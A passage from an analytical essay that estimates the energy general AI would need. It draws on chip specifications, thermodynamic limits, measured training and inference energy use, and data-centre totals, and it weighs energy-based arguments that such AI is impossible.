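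Moving data often takes more energy than computing with it. Wires have capacitance too, in proportion to their length, and shrinking the transistors doesn't bring a separate memory chip much closer. Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, gives the example of caches, the memories built into a processor. The larger caches use the same technology as the smallest one but respond more slowly because they are further from the circuits that calculate. He says that memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. He argues that engineers could easily make a chip capable of 10¹⁹ operations a second, but couldn't deliver data fast enough for it to run at that speed.

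The gap between how fast chips calculate and how fast they fetch data has been growing for years. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most of the world's AI computing. From the mid-2000s to 2025, the speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of the chips' external memory doubled about every 3.3 years.

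### A leading chip of 2026

NVIDIA's specification for Rubin, its 2026 AI chip, lists 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, 1.75 × 10¹⁶ on 8-bit numbers and 3.5 × 10¹⁶ on 4-bit numbers. NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per chip in a datasheet's comparisons, which gives 9.7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule at 8 bits.

Eight bits is a fair middle value for current practice. When the research firm SemiAnalysis tested the language model DeepSeek V4 in 2026, most set-ups used a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers.

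The ordinary processors, networking and power supplies around a chip also use energy. NVIDIA puts 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100 MW site, or 2,500 watts per chip, which lowers efficiency to 7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. If the 100 MW leaves out cooling, adding 20% for it would lower efficiency to about 6 × 10¹². Rubin systems may need less cooling energy than that, because they can run on 45 °C cooling water, and a site designed for this can operate without chillers.

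The largest correction is for utilisation, the share of a chip's possible arithmetic that it performs. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises an essay by Dan Fu, who leads the cloud company's work on low-level GPU software. He puts utilisation at about 20% in leading training runs and often below 10% in inference.

Rubin's specification shows why inference is so inefficient. The chip can fetch roughly 2 × 10¹³ bytes a second from memory and do almost 900 eight-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. But a language model uses each parameter for only two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per token (a word or piece of a word). The chip therefore has to work on more than 400 tokens at once to keep its arithmetic circuits busy.

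| Number format | One chip at full speed | Whole site at full speed | Whole site, 20% utilisation | Whole site, 5% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.2 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹² | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 8-bit | 9.7 × 10¹² | 7 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10¹² | 3.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 4-bit | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 2.8 × 10¹² | 7 × 10¹¹ |

All values are in FLOP per joule. Those in the last two columns are probably too low, because they assume the chip always draws full power, and a chip draws less while waiting. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match a brain. At 8 bits, a system running at that rate would draw about 700 W at 20% utilisation and 2.9 kW at 5%.

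### How fast efficiency has improved

The 1.57-year halving time that Sandberg cited comes from Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues, whose 2011 study traced the energy used per operation back to the first electronic computers. The trend is now called Koomey's law.

AI chips seem to have kept close to it. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the power drawn by a GPU doubled about every 15 years. With speed doubling every 1.43 years, efficiency doubled 1 ÷ 1.43 − 1 ÷ 15 = 0.63 times a year, or once every 1.6 years. They also found that power grew almost twice as fast among the best models as across the whole range, which could lengthen the doubling time for efficiency to about 1.8 years.

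Some researchers who studied more manufacturers and more kinds of device estimate that yearly growth in 16-bit speed is 26 to 37 percentage points lower. With the same growth in power, efficiency would then double only every two and a half to four years. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that those studies give too much weight to chips that few people use, and that they separate AI-specific circuits from the rest. The chips that companies buy are the better guide to how much energy a large AI system needs.

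### Krauss's ten terawatts on today's chips

Krauss puts the power a machine would need to match one mind at 10 TW, which Sandberg calculates corresponds to 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Rubin chips running at 8-bit precision and 20% utilisation would need about 290 MW to perform that many operations per second, roughly 1/35,000 of Krauss's figure. At 5% utilisation they would need 1.1 GW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

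Sandberg's graphics card had already lowered the figure to 16 GW. Rubin chips alone, also at full speed, would draw 41 MW, so about a decade of better chips cut the power needed by a factor of 390.

These figures assume that short numbers are good enough, as they are for today's AI models. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, which Rubin handles much more slowly. With 64-bit numbers, Krauss's machine would draw about 30 GW at full speed, or 0.9% of the world's electricity. His estimate is still more than 300 times higher.

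### The Landauer limit

The minimum energy for erasing a bit, which Carlsmith used to set an upper limit on the brain's computation, follows from a thought experiment. A box contains a single gas molecule, which is in the left half for 0 and in the right half for 1. Erasing the bit means making sure the molecule ends up on the left, wherever it started.

A piston can do this by slowly squeezing the molecule into the left half. At a constant temperature T, a one-molecule gas in a volume V has a pressure of kT ÷ V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up the work as the volume falls from V to V ÷ 2 gives

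minimum energy = kT × ln 2

and all of it leaves the box as heat. No cleverer mechanism can avoid this, because erasure turns two possible states into one and so lowers the entropy of the box by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings have to gain at least as much.

At 300 kelvin (27 °C), erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) gives the same maximum and stresses that the limit applies to a machine that reuses its memory. A computer with an endless supply of blank memory would never have to erase anything, but making that memory blank would take energy.

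Comparing this with chips requires assuming how many bits an operation erases. The research organisation Forethought assumes 8-bit numbers in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which it calls a rough note. An operation turns two of these numbers into one, so it loses 8 bits. Intermediate steps lose a few more, and Forethought rounds the total to 10. At 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, the limit is therefore 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.

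At the physical limit, even performing the 10⁴¹ FLOP in Cotra's evolution anchor would take only 3,300 EJ, or about five and a half years of world energy use.

### How much of that room engineers can use

Ordinary chips are not expected to get close to the limit, because a signal carrying only kT ln 2 of energy is about as strong as thermal noise and would often flip by accident. The chance of an accidental flip falls roughly as e^(−E ÷ kT), where E is the energy barrier between 0 and 1. Keeping that chance down to one in 10²⁰ takes a barrier of about 46 kT, or 66 times the Landauer minimum, not counting energy lost in wires.

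Forethought reports an Epoch AI estimate that the current kind of chip technology could become about 200 times more energy-efficient, which is between seven and eight doublings. These would take about 12 years at one doubling every 1.6 years, or about 30 years at one every four years.

How much a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency would help depends on how much computation general AI requires. With the training methods of 2020, the gain would reduce Cotra's medium-horizon estimate for training from 30,000 EJ to 150 EJ, or three months of world energy use. Her long-horizon estimate would still be more than 800 years of world energy use. Better chips of the present kind could therefore make training physically feasible in the middle of her range, but the top would also require much better training methods.

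### Reversible and neuromorphic computing

Reversible computing avoids Landauer's limit by not erasing information. Adding two numbers normally destroys information, because a result of 7 could come from 3 and 4 or from 2 and 5. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run backwards.

Takahashi and Hayashi give the example of a gate that flips a target bit if a control bit is 1 and otherwise leaves it alone. Using the gate twice restores the target bit's original value. If the target bits start out blank, the gate copies data onto them, and in theory it can do so with as little heat as the designer likes.

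The heat approaches zero only as the gate works ever more slowly. The circuit also needs the blank memory, and has to store its intermediate results or carefully undo them. Takahashi and Hayashi's example is a proof on paper. Experimenters have built small reversible circuits, but nobody has run a leading AI model on one.

Neuromorphic computing copies the layout of the brain, where a synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it to the signal. A chip that did the same would avoid most of the traffic between memory and processor, which wastes a lot of energy in ordinary chips. Existing neuromorphic chips can run small networks efficiently. But developers still train and run the leading models on GPUs and similar chips, so no one has yet shown a large saving at that scale.

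### The brain as a benchmark

If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 12 to 20 watts, it gets 5 × 10¹³ to 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, roughly 35 to 60 times as many as a Rubin site at 8 bits and 20% utilisation. But Carlsmith's range for the brain runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so chips might already be slightly more efficient than the brain or several thousand times less efficient.

Researchers also disagree about how far the brain is from the physical limit. Yudkowsky has argued that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, because a neuron has to pump thousands of ions back across its membrane after every signal. Dividing Forethought's limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule by the brain's 5 × 10¹³ gives a similar figure of 600,000.

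Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, replies that this comparison uses the wrong limit. A synapse does an analogue multiplication and addition, which he says needs at least several orders of magnitude more energy than flipping a single bit. The brain also has to use energy to send signals from one place to another. Cannell concludes that brains are close to the best that any conventional, irreversible machine could do. His evidence is that chip manufacturers are running out of ways to shrink circuits while the brain still has an advantage. If the brain were a million times worse than the limit, he argues, chips should have overtaken it before miniaturisation ended.

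That evidence is weaker than it looks, because chips could stop improving far from the physical limit for other reasons, such as the distance between processor and memory. But Cannell is right that kT ln 2 per bit is not a practical target for a network that has to send reliable signals. The two men are partly answering different questions, one about the limit for abstract bits and the other about working circuits.

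Several critics accepted Cannell's physics for the sake of argument and asked why it mattered. One commenter, habryka, pointed out that a superintelligence could be the size of a factory, and that people already spend most of their energy on things other than running brains. Another compared birds with jets, saying that a bird may use less energy per mile, but a jet carries more passengers and gets there sooner.

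The critics have the stronger argument about energy supply. A 100 MW data centre uses as much power as five million brains, so it could run general AI even if it were far less efficient than a brain. Cannell expected general AI to take about as much training computation as GPT-4, and he conceded that energy is not a tight constraint on the first such systems. He expected energy to matter later, when AI systems compete on cost and become much more capable than people.

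### Dettmers's case that hardware has stopped improving

Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, gives a different reason to think that physical limits will stop general AI. His definition of general AI is wider than the one used here because it also requires the ability to do physical work.

He starts from the rule that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. For years, he says, GPUs also improved exponentially, so developers could get steady gains for roughly steady increases in spending. He thinks performance for the money peaked around 2018, and that manufacturers have since relied on one-time improvements such as specialised circuits, faster memory, and 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. Going below 4 bits brings trade-offs instead of clear gains. He expects better arrangements of whole racks of chips to help until 2026 or 2027. In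 December 2025 he therefore gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years".

NVIDIA's figures support part of this. At full speed on 32-bit numbers, Rubin's standard circuits do only about three times as many operations per joule as the decade-old card in Sandberg's calculation. The rest of the 390-fold gain comes from shorter numbers and from Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. The comparison puts Rubin at a slight disadvantage because Tensor Cores take up much of its area.

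A more recent comparison supports this. The forecast *Slowdown After 2028* puts NVIDIA's H100, from the 2022 Hopper generation, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At 700 watts, the power assumed for a Hopper chip in NVIDIA's datasheet, that is 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. Rubin, four years later, performs 2.2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, only 1.6 times as many. On 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes about twice as fast, Rubin performs 3.4 times as many per joule as the H100.

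But arithmetic per joule is not the same as useful output per joule. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compared Rubin with the best systems of the previous generation, Blackwell, on the number of tokens a language model produced per megawatt. Rubin produced about twice as many when each user received up to 100 tokens a second, and about four times as many at 200. NVIDIA advertises a tenfold gain, but that compares Rubin with Blackwell systems running year-old software. The cloud company CoreWeave measured Rubin's output on an early engineering sample, and Ibarra and colleagues had not verified the results.

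Some of that gain comes from faster memory, which Dettmers expected to keep improving. Rubin can also store each parameter as a 3-bit index into a small table of values. For Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, this would cut the stored data from about 1,490 GB in a common 4-bit format to 1,090 GB, so the chip would have less data to move. Dettmers could call this another one-time improvement, but a doubling in one generation is hard to reconcile with his statement that GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully".

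Fu replies that companies could get more out of the chips they already have. If training uses only 20% of the chips' arithmetic capacity, better software could in principle make them do up to five times as much, and inference has even more room for improvement. He adds that the models of late 2025 were trained on older hardware, so they didn't yet reflect what the newest clusters could do. The two researchers debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers stressed the resources needed to move data and Fu stressed the performance that developers leave unused.

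The gains Fu describes are also limited, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and a busier chip draws more power. Given his argument, Dettmers's deadline of one or two years is probably too early, but the argument doesn't establish that efficiency can keep doubling for decades.

### Slower progress and missing energy

Even if Dettmers is right about hardware, the world could still have enough energy for general AI. If chip efficiency never improved again, a system that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would still draw about a kilowatt. Better algorithms could also keep reducing the energy needed for training, as they did in the earlier calculation, which used Cotra's medium-horizon estimate and held chip efficiency fixed.

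A halt in chip progress would matter more if algorithms also stopped improving. Dettmers thinks they nearly have, because he considers the transformer, the network design behind most language models, close to physically optimal. If he is right, a very large training requirement would stay very large. But he also notes that small companies such as MoonshotAI and Z.ai have come close to matching the best models with few resources, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that further progress requires enormous amounts of energy.

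*Slowdown After 2028* also addresses pace, predicting that the computation used in training will grow three to four times more slowly from sometime between 2027 and 2029. Progress comparable to that of roughly the first six years after ChatGPT would then take another 20 to 25 years. Such a delay wouldn't make general AI impossible.

Electricity is also a small part of the cost of computing, which suggests that it is not what holds developers back at present. Ibarra and colleagues put the full cost of owning and running a Rubin chip at $3.57 an hour. At $50 per megawatt-hour, the 2,500 watts for each chip cost about 12.5 cents an hour, or 3.5% of the total. Tripling the price of electricity would raise the cost of computing by about 7%. A company may still wait years for a grid connection because some places lack power lines and power stations, but these local shortages are little evidence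 of how much energy the world can supply.

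## How much energy today's AI systems use

AI-focused data centres drew about 18 GW on average in 2025, roughly 0.5% of the world's electricity. Stiefel and Coggan's lowest published estimate for a single superintelligence, 970 TW, is about 55,000 times as much. If today's systems were general AI, this comparison would show that energy needs do not rule out general AI, but people disagree about whether they qualify.

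### Training

The largest training run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts the computation at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the round figure of 10¹² FLOP per joule, the conversion to electricity is

5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 10¹² FLOP per joule = 5 × 10¹⁴ joules

and a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is 3.6 × 10¹² joules, so the run would have taken 139 GWh.

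Epoch AI reaches a higher figure, 310 GWh, by starting from the hardware:

1. The run took an estimated 246 million hours of work by NVIDIA H100 chips. At their maximum of 700 watts, that is 172 GWh.
2. The rest of the computing equipment, such as network switches, roughly doubles this to 350 GWh.
3. Cooling and power conversion add 20%, for 420 GWh.
4. Actual power during training averages about three quarters of the peak, which leaves about 310 GWh.

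The result implies 4.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, a plausible figure for a chip from 2022. It also implies that each chip ran at more than half its full speed on 16-bit numbers, well above the 20% that Fu gave for leading training runs. Using shorter numbers could explain the difference. If the chips instead ran at only 20% of full speed, the run could have used nearly 900 GWh. Epoch AI warns that its inputs rely on vague public statements by xAI.

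The world uses 310 GWh of electricity in about six minutes. A one-gigawatt nuclear reactor would take 13 days to generate it.

Older models used much less energy. Kurshan (2023) gives figures for them in *From Pursuit of the Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach*, which lists an "energy wall" among the main obstacles to general AI.

| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Electricity (GWh) | Time the world takes to use as much electricity |
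|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 310 | 6 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 52–62 | 1 minute |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.4 × 10²³ | 1.3 | 1.4 seconds |

Training Grok 4 took about 24 times as much computation as training GPT-4 but only five or six times as much electricity, because the chips had improved. Even so, the electricity used for the largest known training run rose about 240-fold in five years, which is the strongest part of Kurshan's case.

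Kurshan made the trend look worse than it was. The paper compares the energy used to train GPT-4 to a month's output from an average nuclear plant, but the plant in that comparison generates only 100 MW, about a tenth as much as a large reactor. Kurshan also writes that training computation had been doubling every two months since 2020, which would multiply it by 64 each year. According to Epoch AI, it grew about fivefold a year. Kurshan cites a projection that the computing cost of a new model would reach the size of the US economy around 2027, whereas Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million.

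*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an overview for Epoch AI, reports that final training runs took less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments and abandoned models took most of the rest. If xAI followed the same pattern, developing Grok 4 took more than 1.2 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 0.004% of a year's world electricity.

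Developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not published comparable figures, and no outside estimate for those models seems to have appeared by October 2026. The size of the largest known data centre gives a rough ceiling for a training run at a single site. Using all its computing capacity to train one model for 100 days would take about 3 TWh, including cooling. That is ten times the estimate for Grok 4, but only about 0.01% of the world's yearly electricity. A run spread over several sites could use more.

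### Answering a question

The usual unit for a single request is the watt-hour (Wh), which is 3,600 joules. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to count the same equipment. It puts a short chatbot answer at 0.34 Wh, with a range of 0.16 to 0.99 Wh.

Google has published the most detailed measurement of a commercial service. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. They measured energy use at the power supplies of the machines that ran Gemini, added the data centre's overhead, and divided the total by the number of prompts.

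| Part of the system | Wh per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Machines kept idle in case demand rises | 0.02 |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

The total leaves out training, the internet connection and the user's own device. Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient data centres would lower the figure to 0.10 Wh, so a company can more than halve its figure by choosing what to include.

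The median also doesn't show how much energy the most demanding prompts use. Elsworth and colleagues ranked Gemini's models by average energy per prompt, found the model that served the middle prompt, and reported that model's average. They chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. The median is therefore a fair description of ordinary use, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would not give Google's total.

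Google has an interest in a low number, and so does Microsoft, whose researchers estimated 0.31 Wh for a large model in Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*. Their method is easy to follow:

energy per answer = power of the server × overhead × tokens in the answer ÷ tokens per second

Suppose a server with eight H100 chips draws 7.1 kW, overhead adds 20%, and the server produces 2,300 tokens a second across all its users. Each token then takes 3.7 joules, and a 300-token answer takes about 0.31 Wh.

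An independent benchmark supports these figures. The ML.ENERGY project measured 0.21 Wh per answer, for the chips alone, with Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. Google's measurements suggest that total energy use is 1.72 times that of the chips, which gives 0.36 Wh.

A widely quoted 2023 estimate was about 3 Wh per request, which Oviedo and colleagues call outdated. Leading models have since become smaller, and chips and software have become more efficient. The estimate also left out batching, in which a server works on many people's requests at once. Oviedo and colleagues find that estimates that ignore batching and similar techniques overstate the energy use of a commercial service by a factor of 4 to 20.

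Efficiency has also improved quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy for the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. They credit better models with a factor of 23 and fuller use of the machines with a factor of 1.4. Some of the better models are small ones trained to imitate larger ones, so the figures for the two dates are for different models.

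### Long reasoning and agents

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that replies with a median length of 5,000 tokens use 3.9 Wh each, 13 times their estimate for an ordinary reply. Bahi gives 4.7 Wh for a reasoning answer, but nine of the ten estimates behind that number come from a single modelling study.

AI agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line, use far more energy per task than a chatbot uses for a short answer. Bahi puts one task for a coding agent at 150 Wh, about 440 times the energy of a short chat answer. Analysts derived the underlying estimates largely from their own usage records, multiplying the number of tokens by an assumed energy per token.

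Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, directly measured the energy an agent used on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. The agent read files, edited code and ran tests on a server with two recent NVIDIA chips. The average task took about 830 Wh.

That is more than five times Bahi's figure, although the model was fairly small, with 27 billion parameters. The server worked on one task at a time, without batching, and its chips were often nearly idle while the agent ran a test. Each token took 63 times as much energy as when the same server answered many ordinary requests together. The model also had to process more text at each step as the task went on. A commercial service would probably waste less energy, but a leading model is much larger, so 830 Wh could be too high or too low for commercial agents.

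Luo and colleagues also found that the AI chips used only 56% of the electricity during the coding tasks. Processors, fans and power supplies used most of the rest, so any study that measures only the AI chips misses a large part of the energy an agent uses.

A person can use much more electricity with agents than by chatting. A hundred ordinary questions take about 30 Wh. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, imagines someone who gives an agent 24 tasks a day at 100 Wh each. That person would use 2,400 Wh a day, about 7% of the average American's electricity use.

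### The largest sites

Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Tennessee, was the largest AI site in September 2026, with enough power for about 946 MW of computing equipment. By November it ranked second to New Carlisle, a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle at about 1,037 MW. The order is uncertain because these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time.

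The figures give the power a site can supply to its computers, which may be more than the computers use. The figures leave out cooling, which could bring the total for either site to between 1.2 and 1.3 GW at full load, or about 0.04% of the world's electricity use. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

### World totals

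Data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, up 17% from the IEA's figure of 415 TWh for 2024. Electricity demand as a whole grew 3%. The 2025 total is an average of 55 GW, which is 1.7% of the world's electricity by the IEA's count and 0.3% of all the energy the world uses.

AI's share is harder to measure, because ordinary data centres also run some AI and AI-focused ones may do other work. Ritchie, drawing on the IEA's full report, says AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in a year, an average of 18 GW. That was about 0.1% of the world's energy supply.

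According to Bahi, the research firm Gartner puts the electricity use of all data centres at 447 TWh in 2025 and 565 TWh in 2026. Gartner attributes 31% of the 2026 total to servers designed for AI, an average of 20 GW. Ostrovsky says AI used tens of gigawatts by mid-2026, which could mean considerably more. AI's exact share makes little difference to the energy argument, because even if every data centre ran only AI, the total for 2025 would be only 55 GW.

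Nobody outside the companies knows what most of this electricity is used for. Ritchie cites a rough IEA calculation based on 10 billion chatbot queries a day at 1 Wh each, which is a generous estimate. That comes to 3.65 TWh a year, about 2% of the total for AI-focused data centres. Training Grok 4 took another 0.2%. Ritchie suspects that much of the rest goes to AI that people don't deliberately use, such as search summaries, advertising and the selection of social media posts. Epoch AI has estimated that training, experiments and inference each use about a third of AI's power.

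The low figure for the energy used by a chatbot answer is probably right, but it is a poor guide to the industry as a whole, so it makes sense to judge AI's energy use by the totals. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, because more people used AI and gave it harder tasks.

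### Local harm

The strain on electricity supplies has so far been mostly local. According to Ritchie's figures, data centres use more than 20% of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's. A large AI site is also hard for a grid to supply because its demand can swing by more than half its capacity within a second.

The effect of data centres on electricity prices is unclear. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern United States, wholesale electricity cost 76% more in early 2026 than a year before, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some observers blame poor demand forecasts instead. Ostrovsky also cites a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which found that states where electricity use grew tended to have lower retail prices, probably because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid.

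The clearest harm is to air quality in Memphis, where xAI powered its first Colossus data centre with gas turbines that reportedly lacked pollution controls. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines arrived.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 consumed about 750 million litres of water, or 300 Olympic swimming pools, and emitted about 150,000 tonnes of CO₂, as much as 10,500 Americans emit in a year. About three quarters of the water went to the data centre and the rest to producing the electricity. Whether using this much water does any harm depends on how much the area has.

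Google reports that the median Gemini prompt uses 0.26 millilitres of water and emits 0.03 grams of CO₂. The carbon figure accounts for the clean energy Google buys. It would be about three times as high if it were based on the average emissions of the grids Google draws from.

These are good reasons to regulate where companies build data centres and how they power them, but they are not early signs of planetary devastation. Data centres of all kinds cause less than 1% of the world's CO₂ emissions. In 2025, AI-focused data centres released 0.00003 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, about a hundred-thousandth of the forcing from greenhouse gases.

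### The predictions next to the measurements

The table compares the main predictions with Colossus 2 at 946 MW and with the 18 GW average for all AI-focused data centres in 2025.

| Prediction | Power (TW) | Multiple of Colossus 2 | Multiple of all AI-focused data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krauss, one human mind | 10 | 11,000 | 560 |
| Stiefel and Coggan, one brain, corrected, human level only | 78 | 82,000 | 4,400 |
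| Stiefel and Coggan, one brain, as published | 970 | 1 million | 55,000 |
| Stiefel and Coggan, eight billion brains, as published | 7.8 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁴ |

Comparing these predictions with a whole site makes them look closer to actual energy use than they are, since a site can run many AI systems at once for a very large number of people. The agent that Luo and colleagues measured ran alone on a server that drew 1.4 kW. The published figure for one brain is about 700 billion times that.

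Stiefel and Coggan estimate that a computer needs 2.7 × 10¹³ times as much energy as a brain for the same computation. The next table uses the measurements to compare the energy each needs for the same task instead, taking the brain's power as 12 watts. The times for a person are assumptions.

| Task | Machine | Brain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing Go at champion level (AlphaGo, 2016) | 170 kW | 12 W | 14,000 |
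| Fixing a software fault, agent measured alone | 830 Wh | 12 Wh in an hour | 70 |
| Coding task, Bahi's estimate | 150 Wh | 12 Wh in an hour | 13 |
| Writing a short answer | 0.6 Wh | 2 Wh in ten minutes | 0.3 |

The AlphaGo figure comes from Kurshan, who uses it to show how inefficient AI is. The 0.6 Wh for a short answer is Ostrovsky's figure for a free chatbot and includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. The other machine figures don't include training. The agent may not have fixed every fault.

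AI companies have concentrated on tasks that suit computers, and a person's brain does many other things while they type, but neither fact comes close to explaining a factor of 10¹³. Writing an answer and fixing software are better tests than Sandberg's example of sorting a list, because they need language and planning.

### Are these systems general AI?

Current systems can discuss almost any subject, work through long documents, solve competition mathematics problems, and write and test software. Alexander noted that they complete many tasks that take people hours. ChatGPT alone had about a billion weekly users in June 2026. Some people think the best of these systems already qualify as general AI. If they are right, energy cost does not rule out general AI.

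Others think that doing many kinds of intellectual work is not the same as doing all of them. Van Rooij and her colleagues point to failures under careful testing. Kurshan described the models of 2023 as a collection of separate skills, without the overall design that would join them into one mind. People also disagree about how much a system must learn from experience, and how long it must work without supervision, before it counts as general AI.

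A defender of the energy argument can therefore say that it was not about these systems. In their 2023 paper, Stiefel and Coggan had already excluded success at limited tasks. They required a machine to reproduce the highest human abilities, including acting on its own initiative and adapting to new circumstances. They also wrote that building a footpath takes more computation than any advanced AI of the time could perform. Later measurements do not contradict their argument, because there is no agreed example of such a machine to measure.

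But the reply makes the argument much weaker. If intelligence requires computation as complex as a brain's, as Stiefel and Coggan presume, then a machine that runs on a few kilowatts can't count as intelligent. The energy requirement then follows from the definition of intelligence, so nothing an efficient machine does could disprove it.

It also removes most of the argument's practical importance. Stiefel and Coggan wanted to show that a takeover by superintelligent machines is highly unlikely. People who fear a takeover worry about what a machine could do, such as manipulate people or plan better than they can. A machine that did those things on one gigawatt would be just as dangerous if it lacked true intelligence. Similarly, a machine that replaced office workers would have the same effect whether or not it was truly intelligent.

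A defender could drop the definition and argue instead that the remaining abilities will take far more energy than the ones machines already have. This is reasonable, and the rising energy use of training and agents gives it some support. But it is a prediction about abilities nobody has yet built, and the brain simulations are poor evidence for it now that machines write and program on so little power. To reach Krauss's ten terawatts, the missing abilities would have to make a single machine use more than 500 times as much power as all the AI-focused data centres of 2025 combined. A defender would need to explain which abilities would need that much power and why.

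## Power needed to run AI systems in large numbers

One general AI would not noticeably affect the planet's temperature, even if it needed a gigawatt, but billions of them might. If Carlsmith's main range is right, running one machine for every person alive would take between 0.08 and 800 TW, and near the top of that range the claim of devastation becomes true. Whether anyone would run that many depends largely on what they cost.

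### Eight billion copies

Stiefel and Coggan's figure for matching all of humanity, 7.8 × 10¹² TW, assumes a detailed simulation of every brain. Keeping their eight billion but using a functional estimate for each one gives

power = 8 × 10⁹ × FLOP/s per copy ÷ FLOP per joule

The table uses 10¹² FLOP per joule.

| FLOP/s per copy | Power per copy | Eight billion copies (TW) | Multiple of world energy use | Watts per square metre of Earth |
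|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 W | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 kW | 8 | 0.4 | 0.016 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 kW | 800 | 42 | 1.6 |
| 10²¹ | 1 GW | 8 million | 420,000 | 16,000 |

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per copy, running one copy for every person would take about 8 TW, more than twice the world's electricity use. That would be an enormous but survivable burden. The average person already accounts for 2.4 kW of energy use, and each copy would need less than half of that. Solar farms producing 8 TW would cover an area about the size of Turkey, while using gas plants instead would nearly double energy-related carbon emissions.

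If eight billion copies each needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the solar farms to power them would cover more than half of all land. Fuel-burning or nuclear plants would instead release about 3.8 watts of heat per square metre, slightly more than the present forcing from greenhouse gases. Carlsmith considers both 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ plausible, and nobody has measured the true figure, so it is unclear whether running that many copies would be ruinous or only expensive.

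More efficient chips would lower the power in every row by the same factor. A 200-fold gain, which Epoch AI thinks possible with the current kind of technology, would cut 800 TW to 4 TW. Even with that gain, the total at 10²¹ FLOP/s would be 40,000 TW, a third of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. A real data centre working at 8 bits and 5% utilisation gets only 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, which would raise 8 TW to 23 TW.

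A second way to estimate the power for one copy is to count the tokens a language model would have to process. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), started from the speed of speech, about 150 words a minute or roughly 10,000 tokens an hour. Thinking takes more tokens than talking, and a reliable system might need to make 10 to 100 attempts and pick the best, so he estimated that imitating a person takes 10⁵ to 10⁶ tokens an hour. At 3.7 joules per token, the figure in the worked example of Oviedo and colleagues' method, that comes to between 100 W and 1 kW. This agrees well with the lower half of Carlsmith's range, but it assumes that a model of roughly today's size would be good enough.

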